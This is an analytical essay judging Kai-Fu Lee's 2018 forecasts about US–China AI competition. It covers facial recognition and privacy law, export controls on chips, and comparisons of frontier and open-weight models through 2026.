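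The best-known challenge came from Guo Bing, a law professor who sued a Hangzhou safari park in 2019 for requiring annual pass holders to scan their faces. Pressman and Lashinsky (2019), in *Chinese Citizens Want Their Privacy Back*, noted that the government was letting people debate the case online, at least where it concerned commercial use. Guo won in 2020. The court ordered the park to delete his face data and pay him 1,038 yuan, about $160, but it decided the case mainly as a breach of contract and did not rule against facial recognition in general.

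China's Personal Information Protection Law followed in November 2021. Companies now need separate consent to process sensitive data such as faces, and the authorities can fine them up to 5 percent of a year's revenue. Lee's interviewer at Baillie Gifford wrote in 2023 that the law rivalled European and American rules in its reach.

That is a reasonable description of the privacy law's effect on companies. The law also applies to state bodies, which may process personal data only as far as their legal duties require, but those duties are broad. Officials need not notify people if doing so would hinder their work, and the police answer in practice to the Party. In June 2022, officials in the city of Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of more than 1,300 bank customers red, which restricted their movement, when some were trying to protest about frozen deposits. The privacy law did not prevent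 this, but a public outcry led the Party to discipline five officials.

Rules in effect since June 2025 restrict how organisations such as shops and landlords use facial recognition. Businesses must generally offer another way to prove identity, and nobody may install the technology in hotel rooms, public toilets or changing rooms. An organisation that stores the faces of 100,000 people must register with the authorities. Beijing tried to leave AI developers more room by exempting research and the training of algorithms, though the general privacy law still applies to both.

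### Whether police data helped companies

Lee's critics worried about commercial data reaching the state, but data can also pass from the state to companies. Sheehan had put China ahead in access to data from public spaces. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found a way to test whether such access helped. Yang and Yuchtman also discussed the relationship between AI and surveillance at a CSIS event in Washington, *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China* (2022).

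Their study combined police contracts for facial recognition with records of the software each contractor produced. A contract might also help a company by bringing in money or prestige, so the economists tried to separate out the effect of data by comparing contracts from police forces in places with many surveillance cameras and in places with few. More cameras should give a contractor far more video to learn from. Companies with contracts in the places with many cameras later developed substantially more software for customers outside government.

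*AI-tocracy* (2023), a related paper by the same three researchers and Andrew Kao, examined almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Facial recognition companies produced about 49 percent more software in the two years after winning a government contract than before. The paper also found that local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that the technology appeared to make later protests less likely.

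The economists did not observe what data each company received, but inferred its access from the number of cameras. They counted software products, which is a weak measure of quality or sales, and their figures predate the privacy law. Facial recognition is a special case, because the police hold so many pictures of faces. Within that industry, though, their study is better evidence for a data advantage than anything Lee offered, and it comes from the government surveillance he avoided discussing. It also undermines the defence that he was writing only about business, because the same contracts helped companies build commercial products and helped officials control protest.

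### How perception AI turned out

Lee forecast an 80–20 lead for China in perception AI, which was close for cameras and facial recognition. According to The World of Chinese's *Exploring Humanity's Many Possible AI Futures* (2021), smart cameras had saturated China's cities and people were opening parcel lockers with their faces. In a 2019 index by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32. The Asia Society noted that IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had paused or ended some of their work on facial recognition. Lee's view that societies would balance privacy differently holds up here, although he focused more on shoppers than on police.

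The companies that led this wave did much worse than the technology. In 2018 SenseTime was the world's most valuable AI start-up, worth at least $4.5 billion, and Megvii was worth an estimated $2 billion. SenseTime listed in Hong Kong in December 2021 but kept losing money, and by 2024 most of its revenue came from generative AI. Megvii applied to list in Hong Kong, where it planned to raise up to $1 billion, but let the application lapse, and in 2024 it withdrew another in Shanghai. Yitu abandoned its own listing in 2021. American sanctions put off foreign investors, but the companies also had local government customers who paid late and rivals whose software was about as good. That competition follows from Lee's own argument that everyone would soon know the basic methods.

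Lee's category of perception AI also included speech, and Amazon's Echo speaker was one of his examples. Large general models now interpret pictures and speech as well as text, and the strongest are American. China reached something like Lee's 80–20 lead in the use of facial recognition, but the balance across perception AI as a whole is much closer to even.

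## Whether Lee overstated China's lead

Zwetsloot and colleagues called Lee's account of the Chinese technology industry excellent, but they found his comparison with the United States, the part that made the book famous, "overly rosy" about China.

Critics rejected Lee's premise that deep learning was a single finished breakthrough that companies only had to apply. Researchers had laid its foundations decades earlier, and it had advanced through many small and medium-sized innovations, helped by faster hardware and larger data sets. Those innovations were still coming in 2018. If they continued, laboratories doing basic research would keep making discoveries that product companies could not. Lee himself conceded that the United States was much stronger in basic research.

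They also thought Lee was too impressed by Beijing's plans. China's $150 billion semiconductor fund, which other analysts had cited as evidence of the country's strength, had invested only $12 billion since 2014. Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017 alone. Some Chinese megaprojects had even given officials a pretext to move money from good laboratories to well-connected ones.

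The criticism of state funding has only partly held up. Beijing raised further chip funds in 2019 and 2024, with the 2024 fund worth about $47 billion, and Chinese factories now make usable AI chips, though they are worse than Nvidia's and fewer in number. DeepSeek owed little to this state support, since its founder funded it through his hedge fund. The state is more involved elsewhere. Investors with government ties took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, according to *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

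The best defence of Lee came from his reviewers, who said he was correcting people who underrated China but went too far himself. They also acknowledged that his forecasts for business AI and vehicles were cautious. But readers remembered the title and the tone, and The Economist's headline was "In the struggle for AI supremacy, China will prevail".

Jeffrey Ding, one of the three reviewers, had already tried to measure China's strength in AI. His *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, published at Oxford in March 2018, scored China and the United States on hardware, data, research and commercial activity. China got 17 points out of 100 and the United States 33, with China ahead only in access to data.

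Ding's later work is harder for Lee to answer, because Ding accepts that applying a technology matters more than inventing it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argued that countries gain most from something like electricity when they train enough ordinary engineers to spread it through the whole economy. But he thought China was bad at this. In the international rankings he used in a 2023 article, China averaged about 14th for its ability to innovate and 47th for its ability to spread new technology.

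Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford went further in Foreign Affairs in June 2020. They thought China was less likely to overtake the United States in AI than Japan had once seemed to be in computers. They argued that a government can plan imitation, but that invention depends on people being free to pursue controversial ideas, which Chinese censorship discourages. They also expected deep learning to reach diminishing returns, so the lead would go to whoever found a way for machines to learn from less data.

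### Discovery and implementation since 2018

LLMs depended on new discoveries, and most of the important ones were American. In June 2017, a few weeks after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, eight researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind nearly every LLM. Earlier language networks processed text one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once, so developers can divide the work among thousands of chips and train on far more text.

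In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that the error of such models falls steadily as developers add computing power, text and parameters. They found that each tenfold increase in computing power reduced a standard measure of error by about 11 percent.

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of what models can do. Since that release, the best models have gained 14 points a year on the index, compared with 6 for models that do not reason this way.

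Lee could reply that all of this is still deep learning, so no second breakthrough on the same scale has come. That may be true, but his forecast depended on original research becoming less important, and it remained very important. Zwetsloot and colleagues described the pattern better. Frey and Osborne were right that discovery still mattered but wrong about where it would come from, since the next advances came from giving deep networks more data and computing power.

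Lee was right, however, that Chinese engineers would follow quickly. DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's, and published an account of how it worked. DeepSeek had also developed methods of its own, which fits poorly with Frey and Osborne's view of China as an imitator. Its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each piece of text, and it compresses what it stores about earlier text to save memory. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek trained V3 with about a sixth of the computing power that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two years earlier. An updated V3 scored 136.5 on the index, against 125.8 for the original GPT-4.

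Lee also expected AI to remain a set of narrow tools. McAfee noted that Lee thought general intelligence might be centuries away. On that assumption it made sense to forecast each wave separately, since each task would need different data and one country could lead in cameras while another led in office software. A single LLM now translates, writes programs and answers chemistry questions, so a lead in general models is an advantage in many fields at once.

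### Computing power and export controls

Lee thought that once a company had enough computing power, data would decide who won. LLM developers still do not have enough. They need chips to run experiments before training a model, to train it, and to serve it to customers. Sheehan's 2019 remark that chips might come to matter more than user data was a better guide on this point than the book.

Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the best chips, with some reversals:

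- October 2022: The Commerce Department required licences to export certain advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories make some chips, according to Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025).
- October 2023: An update closed loopholes in the first rules, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts. It stopped Nvidia from selling the H800, a chip with slower connections that the company had designed to stay within the 2022 limits.
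- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.
- January 2026: The Commerce Department began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, where it had previously presumed it would refuse. The United States was to receive 25 percent of the proceeds, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).
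- November 2026: The department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips in other countries.

The November rule addresses a gap in the earlier ones, which covered shipments of chips but let Chinese companies rent the same chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Developers train leading models on many thousands. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers.

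Observers disagree about what the controls have achieved. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, attributes a gap that may reach nine months to the controls, China's still-maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, stresses that Chinese developers have caught up by doing more with less computing power.

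These accounts are compatible. A shortage of chips gives engineers a strong reason to economise, and DeepSeek's engineers wrote special code to get around the H800's slow connections. They would still have done better with more chips. American companies can also read DeepSeek's papers and use the same methods in far larger data centres. On balance the controls have probably held China back, though nobody can say by how much, because Chinese companies have both smuggled and rented chips.

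Lee told Fortune in November 2026 that the controls had shaped Chinese companies' strategy but were not the main reason those companies used less computing power. He said they were frugal anyway, because they existed to make money rather than to be first to artificial general intelligence. But in 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Lee may be right about companies with investors to satisfy, but DeepSeek is the example people usually have in mind, and Liang knew its constraints better than Lee did.

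In the same interview, Lee said it was reasonable to doubt China's ability to make breakthroughs and that the United States was "way ahead on that". He had thought much the same in 2018, but the concession is more damaging now, after several years in which breakthroughs decided who had the best models.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Lee now puts China's open-weight models six to twelve months behind the leading American ones, which is at least as pessimistic as most outside estimates. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. It also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

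Some reports of near parity use a different measure. Caixin's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) says the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7 percent apart in Stanford's AI Index. That comparison uses scores from Arena, a website where visitors choose the better of two anonymous answers. Leading models score around 1,500, so a 2.7 percent difference means people prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Many of the visitors' questions are easy enough for both models to answer well.

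Harder tests show a larger gap. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April. DeepSeek's own results suggested V4 was about two months behind the best American models, but CAISI estimated eight months. On one mathematics competition, V4 solved 97 percent of the problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

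CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls, so it isn't a neutral party. But it committed to its tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 was cheaper to use than a similarly capable American model on five of seven tests, which is a result in DeepSeek's favour.

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that China had caught up. K3 had beaten the leading American models on Arena's test of building web pages. It also outscored Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on text and cost 40 percent less. A week later UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave reason to doubt that China had caught up. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed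 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the best American models did so on about 20.

These tests covered only hacking, where K3 still did better than any earlier open-weight model. The gap in that field had also been shrinking. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that two earlier Chinese models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025. In *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026), Samm Sacks called the overall American lead "narrow and fragile". China has not matched the United States, but it is much closer than Frey and Osborne expected.

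The gap in investment is far larger. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to the AI Index. In 2017, as Lee's book stressed, China was ahead of the United States in AI venture funding. Venture funding and private investment aren't identical measures, and private investment leaves out much of what the Chinese state spends, but neither point comes close to explaining the reversal.

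China does better when judged by how widely its open-weight models are used. Researchers from MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that Chinese models made up about 17 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, uses Kimi K3 for much of his daily work and told the Associated Press that "the open frontier is becoming increasingly Chinese-built" (*Meet the American techies who don't care where 'good enough' AI models*, 2026). Downloads don't measure revenue or how much people use a model, but this is the sort of success Lee expected from companies that compete on price and speed.

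### How business AI and autonomous AI turned out

Lee expected the United States to lead China in business AI by 70 to 30 in about 2023. Cloud spending is a rough guide to each country's share, because companies increasingly keep their records and run their models in the cloud. The research firm Canalys put China's spending on cloud infrastructure at about $40 billion in 2024, an eighth of the world total, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google took most of the rest. Lee was therefore right that the United States would lead, but he probably overestimated China's share.

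This also fits Ding's argument that China has difficulty spreading technology. Beijing has since tried to fix the problem with a 2025 plan that calls for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach 70 percent adoption by 2027. The economist Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI faster than the US*, thinks that for the rest of Asia, China's ability to deploy AI widely may matter more than who has the smartest model. If she is right, Lee may have been early rather than wrong about the age of implementation, but Beijing's plan only sets a target and does not show that AI has been widely adopted.

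Autonomous AI took longer than Lee thought, and McAfee was closer on the timing. Lee wrote of Uber without drivers "in a couple of years", and McAfee replied that self-driving cars seemed to be getting further off. They got lost in snow, failed in heavy rain, and relied on networks that vandals could fool by altering road signs.

Lee was closer on the balance between the countries. He expected it to move from 10–90 to 50–50, and an even split is a fair score for the wave as a whole. In 2023 Google's sister company Waymo gave over 700,000 driverless rides in the United States, while Baidu gave about 3 million rides in China, many of them with a safety driver. By the end of 2025 Waymo was giving around 450,000 paid rides a week and Baidu about 250,000 fully driverless ones, but China also had other operators, such as Pony.ai and WeRide. China led in factories, installing 54 percent of the world's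 new industrial robots in 2024, although many of those repeat fixed movements and need little AI.

### The jobs forecast

Lee predicted that by around 2033 AI would be capable of doing 40 to 50 percent of US jobs, and he expected mass unemployment to follow. Atkinson, who had dismissed this half of the book as bad economics, has long argued that when machines make things cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, which creates other jobs. McAfee agreed that demand for work has no obvious end, but thought it mattered more whether AI would require more skill from workers, as bulldozers did, or less, as the cotton gin did. He expected it to require more because Lee himself described AI as a set of specialised tools. That reasoning is weaker now that one model can do many kinds of work. Unemployment has not yet reached the scale Lee feared, but his forecast has about seven years left.
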